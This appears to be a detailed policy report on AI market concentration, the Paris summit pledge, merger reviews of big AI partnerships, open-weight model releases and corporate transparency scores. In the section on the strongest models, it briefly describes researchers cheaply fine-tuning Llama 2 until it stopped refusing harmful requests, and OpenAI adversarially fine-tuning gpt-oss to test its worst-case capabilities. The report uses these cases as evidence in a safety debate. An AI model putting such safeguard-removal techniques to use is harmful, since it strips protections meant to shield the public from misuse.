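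The score of 2,220 mostly reflects the decision to count only five developers, since five companies with equal shares would score 2,000. That narrow definition makes sense for asking who can train the largest models. The wider market matters more to a hospital or university that wants to rent chips, and the five developers used less than half of the supply in that market.

### Models and users

Revenue would be the natural measure of the model market, but Google and Meta earn much of their AI revenue inside their search, advertising and cloud businesses. Researchers therefore use several substitutes, and each has problems.

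*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of AI prices, estimates market shares from indirect evidence because AI companies do not publish how much they sell. It uses traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of competing models, and counts the frontier models that each organisation has released. For *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 American businesses and estimated how they divided their spending on models. Anthropic, which Menlo partly owns, had the largest estimated share.

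| Measure of the model market | Date | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated market shares | Early 2026 | 2,086 |
| American business spending | 2025 | At least 2,770 |
| Traffic on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 1,149 |
| Frontier models released, by organisation | 2025 | About 490 |
| Frontier models released, by country | 2025 | About 4,000 |

The market is highly concentrated by the first two measures but not by the next two. The first two probably describe the market for paying customers better. OpenRouter appeals to developers who like to switch between models, and its data exclude purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Release counts give a model with a few hundred users the same weight as one with hundreds of millions.

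The last two rows describe the same 164 models. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American organisations 68. Many companies compete, but nearly all of them come from these two countries. Akimitsu reports that the index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the latest figure is based on only 23 models. China's share is higher in usage on OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% in July 2026.

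Concentration within OpenRouter depends on the task. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports an HHI for each type of use in 2025. A few commercial providers dominated translation, programming, and legal and health questions, while other uses were more evenly spread. A company that needs a programming assistant may therefore have fewer realistic choices than the overall HHI suggests.

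The Menlo Ventures survey also shows that a market can change leaders without becoming less concentrated. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50% to 27%, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Together, the three companies contributed about 2,690 points to the HHI in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025. OpenAI's early lead did not protect it, which is good for competition, but the HHI does not measure which company leads. The 2025 shares are already out of date, since Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

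User numbers are the least helpful measure of concentration. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has around a billion users. Meta announced a billion monthly users for its assistant in May 2025, and Google reported 750 million for its Gemini app in early 2026. Many people use more than one of these products, and some come across Meta's assistant only because it appears in WhatsApp, so adding the figures together would not give meaningful market shares.

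### Prices

Businesses usually pay for models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020. In February 2025 Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model. Du calculates that the median price fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026.

Cheap models account for most of the fall in prices. In Du's data, prices halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest group and every 1.5 years for the middle group, though individual prices vary widely around those trends. Prices for the most expensive models show no clear trend. Competition has helped buyers who want the best available model much less than those who are content with last year's quality.

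DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, briefly looked likely to reduce this concentration. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, for $0.55 per million tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for a comparable model, o1. Du concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power rather than cost. This is plausible but not certain, because DeepSeek may have sold R1 at a loss and the two models were not identical. A few months later, OpenAI released a better reasoning model, o3, at $10, so the leading developer could still charge a large premium for a new model.

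### Companies that entered and left

Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the model market fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% three years later, and that DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. Two other important entrants, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, started in 2023.

Some of these companies are less independent than they look. ASML bought about 11% of Mistral in 2025. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and then agreed to rent one of xAI's largest data centres to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted business relationships from over 13,000 public documents and found investment links between Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months they covered. Google invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it, yet an HHI counts them as separate firms.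 Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that, across the industry, a customer can choose among many models that all depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier.

Other start-ups gave up competing at the frontier without going bankrupt. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which had been building a rival chatbot, and paid to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept a few months later. These deals remove a competitor much as a takeover would, but because the original company continues to exist, it is less clear that merger law applies.

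### Trends before and after February 2025

If the Paris pledge had reduced concentration, at least one of these series should have improved afterwards, or worsened more slowly. Du's figures for the model market are the most useful here because they cover three years:

| Period | HHI at start | HHI at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | 4,558 | 3,215 | −1,343 |
| Early 2024 to early 2025 | 3,215 | 2,290 | −925 |
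| Early 2025 to early 2026 | 2,290 | 2,086 | −204 |

Concentration continued to fall after the pledge, but at less than a quarter of the previous year's pace. Some slowing was likely anyway, since concentration has more room to fall when one company dominates the market. By the current American threshold, the market was still highly concentrated in early 2026. Du describes it as only "moderately concentrated" since early 2025, but uses the old threshold.

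No other series turns towards less concentration around the time of the summit. The hyperscalers' share of computing power rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The clearest break in token prices came in May 2024, nine months before the summit. The price of renting AI chips turned upward in early 2026, rising about 30% as OpenAI and Anthropic bought more capacity, which hurts new competitors.

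The evidence from Cen and colleagues is mixed. They find that the best-connected 10% of organisations have held a growing share of business relationships since late 2023, and conclude that concentration is rising. But the reciprocal of their HHI, the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, has also trended upwards, so concentration is falling by that measure. Both can happen at once if the number of organisations grows quickly, because the top 10% then includes more of them. Cen and colleagues count relationships instead of sales, so a $10 million partnership can count as much as a $10 billion one.

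Concentration might have risen faster without the pledge, but there are several better explanations for what happened.

### Other explanations

Capital spending is the most likely reason computing power is becoming more concentrated. The hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and were on course for about $770 billion over the year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Few other companies can borrow or earn that much. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing power and expand a third faster than everyone else. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Growth that fast would require enormous investment, but the example shows how a market with many suppliers today could become much more concentrated.

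Cheaper training works against concentration. Du compares DeepSeek-V3, which cost an estimated $5.4 million to train, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at $340 million. Chinese and American companies paid similar amounts per calculation, so DeepSeek-V3 was cheaper because it needed about 115 times fewer calculations. Du credits its design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. That must have helped, but the comparison exaggerates the gain, because GPT-4.5 was unusually large and the $5.4 million leaves out research and failed experiments. Still, a company with a moderate budget built a competitive model in December 2024, before the Paris summit.

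Free models put pressure on prices because any cloud company can offer a model once its developer releases the weights, and competition then pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Du argues that major open releases lead closed developers to cut their prices, and points to DeepSeek-V2, which launched in May 2024 at $0.14 per million tokens. But OpenAI released GPT-4o the same month at $5, far below the $30 it had charged for GPT-4. OpenAI must have planned at least some of that cut before it saw DeepSeek's price, so we cannot tell from the timing how much each company influenced the other.

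American export controls have opened up the Chinese chip market to Huawei and others, but they also limit the Chinese developers that have done much to reduce concentration in models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Du suggests that scarcity may have forced Chinese developers to become more efficient, which is possible, although they would have had good reasons to save money anyway.

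A new American rule also restricts renting. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule came too late to affect the figures above. But unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to rented computing power. If other developers are in the same position, the rule could concentrate the model market more than any summit pledge has opened it up.

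### The competition authorities' principles

Unlike the governments in Paris, competition authorities can block mergers and punish anti-competitive conduct. The officials who wrote their voluntary principles also decided the cases, so these principles are a better test of whether soft law can affect concentration.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) acted first. In May 2023 it began a review of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The review followed a government white paper that had asked regulators to consider their approach to AI, according to the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023). In September the CMA proposed seven principles for companies. It wanted developers to have "ongoing ready access to key inputs", customers to have enough choice of models and the ability to switch, and the market to sustain both open and closed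 business models. It also called for transparency, accountability and fair dealing, such as not forcing customers to buy products as a bundle.

The final version of the CMA's principles, published in its *AI Foundation Models* update of 11 April 2024, has six principles because the CMA merged flexibility into choice (JD Supra, *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models*). The CMA "urges firms to align their business practices" with them (quoted by the law firm Bristows). It also warned that partnerships between leading companies could strengthen their market power, but said it had to assess each partnership on "its individual facts and merits", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

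On 23 July 2024, the heads of four authorities issued the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) for the European Commission, the CMA, the US Justice Department and the FTC. According to Akin Gump's *US, EU and UK Competition Authorities Publish Joint Statement on AI Competition* (2024), they named fair dealing, interoperability and choice as principles that would help competition, and wanted to address risks early because AI was developing so fast.

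The authorities avoided promising new powers. They said they would act "guided by our respective laws" (Benton Institute, *Joint Statement on Competition in Generative AI Foundation Models and AI Products*), and the Justice Department (2024) announced that the authorities would use their "available powers". The law firm Mintz (2024) noted that they mentioned no specific enforcement action. Three of the four signatories, including both Americans, had left office by the end of January 2025.

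### Decisions on the big partnerships

The authorities reviewed four major deals under merger law, and did not block any of them.

| Deal | Authority and date | Result | Deciding legal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | CMA, September 2024 | Cleared | It was a merger, but Inflection was too weak a competitor for it to matter much |
| Microsoft and Inflection | European Commission, September 2024 | Dropped | An EU court had ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review |
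| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | No power to review | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | No power to review | Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | No power to review | Microsoft had influence from 2019, but had not since moved to full control |

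The Amazon decision is the clearest example of the law limiting the principles. Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also supplied much of its computing power, so the partnership raised the concerns about access and market power that the CMA had described in April. But the merger rules applied only if Anthropic earned more than £70 million in Britain, or if the two companies overlapped and together had at least 25% of a market. Neither condition was met, so the CMA did not assess whether the deal harmed competition.

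The Microsoft and OpenAI case ended in a similar way after about 15 months. Joel Bamford, who oversaw mergers at the CMA, said that the decision did not give the partnership a "clean bill of health" on competition and that the authority had to stay within the powers Parliament had given it. The European Commission had already decided in June 2024 that the deal was not a merger because Microsoft had not gained lasting control. The FTC published a staff report in January 2025 on the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with AI developers, but did not challenge them.

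The Inflection case is the strongest evidence that the authorities adapted to AI. The CMA decided that hiring a team and licensing its technology could count as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company, which matters for similar deals in the future. But the CMA based this decision on its interpretation of the word "enterprise" in a 2002 law, and could have reached it without publishing any principles.

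The principles may have influenced which deals the authorities examined. The CMA asked for comments on the Amazon and Inflection deals 13 days after its April 2024 paper, and on Google's stake in Anthropic a week after the joint statement. However, it had opened its review of Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, before it issued either document. The same officials were worried about partnerships throughout, and that worry probably led to both the principles and the reviews.

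Companies may also have changed their behaviour under regulatory scrutiny. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, two weeks before the joint statement. It said the seat was no longer necessary because OpenAI's new board was making progress, but regulators could also have treated the seat as a sign of control in a merger review. If regulatory pressure contributed to the decision, the threat of an investigation is a more convincing explanation than a request to follow voluntary principles.

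### Cases since 2025

Most newer cases concern how dominant companies use their existing products. In July 2025 the Italian competition authority began investigating Meta for placing its AI assistant in WhatsApp. It later widened the case to cover new terms that would keep rival chatbots off the service, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms. The European Commission opened its own case on the terms the same month, and Brazil's authority followed in January 2026. The Commission also began investigating whether Google unfairly uses publishers' content in its AI products.

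Keeping competitors off WhatsApp would clearly breach the principles of choice and fair dealing. But the authorities are relying on laws against abuse of a dominant position, which are decades older than the principles. Italy's national authority did not sign the joint statement, which suggests that an authority with the right law does not need the principles to act.

Google's stake in Anthropic came up again in an American case about its search engine. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its investments in AI companies, but it dropped the request in March 2025, saying a forced sale could have unintended consequences. That September, the judge banned Google from making exclusive deals to distribute products including its Gemini app. The ban should help rival assistants get onto phones, and unlike the joint statement, it is enforceable in court.

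Britain has come closest to turning the principles into binding rules. When the CMA published its final principles in 2024, it was considering how to use a digital markets bill before Parliament, according to SCL's *CMA issues report on foundation models*. The bill became law, and in October 2025 the CMA used it to designate Google as having "strategic market status" in search. The designation covers the AI summaries in Google's search results but not the separate Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of those summaries while still appearing in ordinary search. The principles may have helped the CMA decide what to propose, but before the new law it could only have urged Google to agree.

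## Open-weight releases and disclosure by AI developers

The governments in Paris promised to avoid market concentration and also said that AI should be open. The promise of openness is easier to check, because every release of a model's weights has a date and researchers regularly score how much developers disclose. Developers in China, France and the United States have all moved between open and closed models since 2023, citing commercial, national and safety reasons. The most influential open release came three weeks before the Paris statement.

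| Date | Developer | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Meta | Llama | Approved researchers only, then leaked |
| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 | Open, with limits |
| August 2023 | Alibaba | Qwen-7B | Open |
| September 2023 | Mistral | Mistral 7B | Open |
| February 2024 | Mistral | Mistral Large | Closed |
| July 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1 | Open, with limits |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek | V3 | Open |
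| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | Open |
| *February 2025* | | *Paris statement* | |
| April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 | Open, with limits |
| May 2025 | Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed |
| July 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Open |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss | Open |
| September 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| December 2025 | Mistral | Large 3 | Open |
| April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | Closed |
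| July 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Open |
| August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | Open, with limits |

### Meta

Meta did more than any other American company to make open-weight releases normal. It let almost anyone download Llama 2, a capable model, and use it commercially, but companies with over 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence, which kept out its biggest rivals.

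Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in a July 2024 essay. He wanted to avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem", according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. He also made a patriotic case, describing America's advantage as "decentralized and open innovation" in a passage reproduced in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*. Giving models away cost Meta few sales at the time because the company earned nearly all its money from advertising. Free models also made it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge for theirs.

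A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. Meta was now aiming for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, and he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. Meta was also struggling commercially. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that critics had alleged that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmark tests. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of AI at Meta.

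Wang's team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights closed, though Meta planned to release an open version later, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* describes the new generation as models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for. This undercut Meta's 2024 business case for releasing weights, because a company that sells access to its best model loses revenue by giving that model away.

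Meta returned to promoting openness in August 2026. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and criticised rivals who think AI is too dangerous for wide distribution. Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, the same day. It also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, 2026). TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* doubted that Meta had the will or ability to carry out his vision.

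Meta released the promised model about nine weeks later. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely version 1.2 with extra safety training (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). The model was Meta's best when the company promised to open it, but by the time of the release Meta had two newer ones. In September, Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Three days before the open release, it launched Muse Wonder, which it kept closed.

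Wang then said that Meta would generally keep its strongest models closed, for reasons of both safety and capabilities, though he also wanted most of the world's AI to run on American open models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). Five weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two remarks may be compatible if Zuckerberg meant labs that keep a model entirely to themselves, not labs that sell access to it.

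Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions "limited commercial terms". According to Lambert, a company that uses the model in its products needs a separate licence if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month. Products must display "Built with Muse", and the conditions also cover the model's outputs. A start-up can therefore build on Muse Spark Open for free, while a large cloud company has to negotiate with Meta.

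European law also gives companies a reason to open their weaker models. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open models from some documentation requirements, unless a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Meta's Muse Spark Open may not qualify, since its licence excludes larger companies and so is arguably not free and open. Unlike the Paris statement, the exemption is part of a law backed by fines.

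### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and had little need to earn money from its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that open source was more cultural than commercial, and that it earned the company respect and helped it attract talented people. He also thought a closed model gave only a temporary lead. Six months later, DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows almost any use.

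Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has a more ordinary reason to release open weights. It runs China's largest cloud business, and companies that build products on Qwen may well rent computers from Alibaba. It has opened dozens of small and medium models but kept some of its strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, closed, so it was following Wang's rule about a year before he announced it. Constantin reported that in October 2026 Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence, an argument that also promoted Qwen.

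Moonshot built its business on a closed chatbot, Kimi, which lost ground in China after R1 came out. It released its next big model, Kimi K2, with open weights in July 2025. According to Lambert, some prominent open developers now use their licences to claim a share of the revenue when other companies sell access to their models, and Moonshot is one of those trying to earn money from open models.

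The Chinese government has an interest in open-weight releases. American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to chips, and many foreign customers don't want to send their data to a Chinese company. Open weights let these customers run the model on their own machines, so Chinese models spread abroad in places where a Chinese online service might not.

Mistral, a Paris company, started with open models in 2023 and presented them as an alternative to closed American ones. In February 2024 it kept its strongest model closed and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained that commercial sales would pay for expensive research. After the Paris summit, Mistral kept Mistral Medium 3 closed, then opened the larger Mistral Large 3. It announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 but had not released the weights when Lambert was writing. The French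 government sees Mistral as a national champion and, during the EU's negotiations over the AI Act, argued for lighter rules on models like Mistral's, whether open or closed.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that changing this was not its highest priority. In August, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and Altman said he wanted the world to build on AI made in the United States and based on democratic values. Two days later, OpenAI launched a stronger model, GPT-5, and did not release its weights.

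In July 2025, five months after the American government refused to sign the Paris statement, the White House also encouraged open-weight models in its AI Action Plan, which described them as having geostrategic value. A year later, Zuckerberg was asking Washington to lower barriers for open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) that Meta presented Muse Spark Open as a match for the leading Chinese models.

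### Comparing developers by country

China signed the Paris statement and the United States did not, so China's lead in open-weight models at first glance suggests that the statement was effective. By Lambert's account, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one in early October 2026. Muse Spark Open and the first model from the American start-up Reflection then roughly halved the gap between the two countries, but two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, were still ahead.

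DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before governments endorsed the Paris statement on 11 February. Alibaba and Mistral had been releasing open models since 2023. These developers were already doing what their governments later promised, which is a simple case of selection. The companies themselves did not sign the statement.

Companies' decisions after the summit are more informative, and they show little difference in the signatories' favour. In China, Moonshot opened the weights of its main model. In France, Mistral closed one important model and opened another. In the United States, OpenAI opened two models, while Meta closed its best ones and then opened an older one. With so few companies, a single decision by Meta or Moonshot could reverse any comparison of averages.

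On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris statement, the Chinese search company Baidu announced that it would open its next model, Ernie 4.5. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long defended closed models, and the timing makes Baidu the best case for the statement having an effect. But Li told investors a few days later that DeepSeek had taught him how much openness helps a model to spread. DeepSeek's R1 had the same influence on Altman in the United States, which refused to sign the statement. Both decisions are therefore explained by a rival's success rather than by the statement.

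### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The main measure of disclosure is an annual index by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each. The indicators include whether a company disclosed how much computing power it used for the final training run, how it pays the people who produce its training data, and what risks it tested for before release. Open weights count for only one of the 100 points.

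The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an announcement by some of the same researchers, presented this as a decline across the industry, while acknowledging that the criteria had changed. The changes in the criteria and in the list of companies both matter a great deal when comparing the two scores.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covered 14 developers and used the same 100 indicators as the first edition in 2023. For 2025 the team rewrote the list, making several indicators stricter and adding indicators on new subjects, including seven on how companies monitor their models after release. Five developers from 2024 dropped out, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined, so only nine companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025.

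| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The average score for these nine companies fell by 6 points, compared with 17 for the whole index. Most of the index's drop therefore comes from the change in which companies were included. The five that left had averaged 63 in 2024, and the four that joined averaged under 22 in 2025. The 6-point drop may also partly reflect the stricter indicators, under which a company could lose points even if it published exactly the same information in both years.

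The team also changed how it collected information. In 2024, every company in the index submitted a report, often with facts it had never published before. In 2025, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit one, down from 74%, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Some of the decline may therefore reflect less patience with a long questionnaire, although companies that refuse to answer one are also disclosing less.

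Some companies clearly disclosed less. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI notes, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training. Meta's disclosure got much worse even though its weights stayed open. The team scored it on open-weight models all three times. Its Llama 2 came first of ten in 2023, as Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows, but in 2025 Meta came last of the six companies present in every edition. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret, because the team scored it on the open-weight Mistral 7B in 2024 and the closed-weight Mistral Medium 3 in 2025 (Stanford CRFM, 2025, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*).

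Open-weight developers scored higher than closed ones in 2025, with an average of 50 against 35. But two of the five open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, raise that average with a mean score of 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30, which is below the average for closed developers.

The type of customer a company serves explains its level of disclosure better than open weights do. IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon sell mainly to other businesses, and corporate buyers often demand documentation. Among the other nine companies, the three open developers score almost the same on average (30) as the six closed ones (28).

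Companies from the countries that signed the Paris statement score lower on the index than American companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral average 25, while the nine American companies average 43, or 37 without IBM. This is no better as evidence about the statement's effect than the count of open models, because a few unusual companies strongly influence both comparisons. How countries compare also depends heavily on what "open" means, since China leads in releasing weights but trails in disclosure.

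Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also scored slightly higher than those that did not. Mistral signed the code but scored only 18. Selection could explain the small gap, because companies that already disclose more have less reason to avoid signing a code about disclosure.

The team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the 2025 paper, so citations dated 2026 still refer to the December 2025 scores.

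### The dispute over the strongest models

The main safety argument against open weights is that nobody can take them back. If OpenAI discovers that criminals are using a closed model to write malware, it can block their accounts or change the model for everyone. If it has released the weights, it can do neither, because copies are already on thousands of computers.

Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 the researchers Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish took the largest chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained it further on examples of compliance. This cost them less than $200, and afterwards the model almost never refused. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it would have to work without the filters that surround a closed model. In the documentation that Lambert quotes, Meta also advises developers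 to add their own filters, which well-meaning developers will probably do but criminals won't.

In a 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that open models should be safer because many people can examine them. This is partly right, since outside researchers have learned a great deal from open weights, including how easily safeguards can be removed. But the weights don't let them see a model's training data or its developer's internal tests, and Meta disclosed less about both over time.

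He also argued that the right comparison is with what people can already find on Google. A model adds little danger if it repeats a textbook, but a lot if it helps a beginner through the difficult steps of making a pathogen. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure this added danger by training the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, the gpt-oss model was only slightly better than open models that anyone could already download. These results supported releasing gpt-oss, but the same test could count against releasing a stronger model.

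Zuckerberg's reply about power is the most relevant to market concentration. He wrote that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power can keep bad actors in check. In 2026 he added that control of superintelligence by a few people, companies or governments would be worse for everyone else, as ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026).

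Whether defenders' greater resources are enough to protect them depends on the threat. A large company with a good model can find and fix the holes in its software before a small gang exploits them, if it gets the model early enough. In biology the attacker has a bigger advantage, because one person could release a pathogen in a day, while a government might need months to produce a vaccine, however many computers it has. The argument for openness is therefore stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, but a developer that releases a model's weights can't limit them to one use.

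Meta's current policy also fits poorly with Zuckerberg's argument about power, which requires everyone to have similar models. Under Wang's rule, Meta keeps its best models and the public gets older ones. The policy is still a reasonable compromise on safety, because Meta prevents little harm by holding back a model weaker than the Chinese ones already available for download, and the delay gives defenders some time with the stronger models first. It does much less to spread power, since the few companies at the frontier stay ahead.

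Governments have had the same disagreement. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them for now, because there was too little evidence to justify either banning them or guaranteeing that they would stay unrestricted. A summit commitment to release developers' strongest models would have alarmed governments worried about security and required Mistral and Alibaba to give away models they sell. A commitment to withhold those models would have been a problem for China and France, whose companies compete by releasing open models. The Paris signatories could all accept the word "open" because they left each country to decide what it required.

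## The White House commitments of 2023 and the G7 reporting scheme

In the Paris statement, governments made promises about an industry that had mostly not signed it. In July 2023, by contrast, seven American AI companies themselves made eight promises to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. Researchers have since scored all 16 companies against those promises. The G7 adopted a similar code of conduct in December 2023, and since 2025 the OECD has collected companies' reports on how they follow it.

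### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

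The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies promised to:

- have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming);
- share information about risks with other companies and governments;
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own employees;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks;
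- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them;
- do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of these commitments concerns market concentration or open weights. The promise to protect unreleased weights comes closest, but it is aimed at thefts and leaks, like the leak of Meta's first Llama model. It does not stop a developer from releasing weights on purpose, and Meta signed in the same month that it released Llama 2. Any effect on competition would be incidental. For example, testing and security cost a small developer proportionally more, though it can avoid that cost by not signing.

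The July text covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then meant GPT-4 and its rivals. Read literally, it let a company release an untested model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without breaking its commitment. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's previous best.

The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on the commitments, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which removed the most direct way for them to become American law.

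### How researchers scored the signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. Two of the researchers independently scored 16 companies on every indicator, giving 480 scores each, using only what each company had published itself by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

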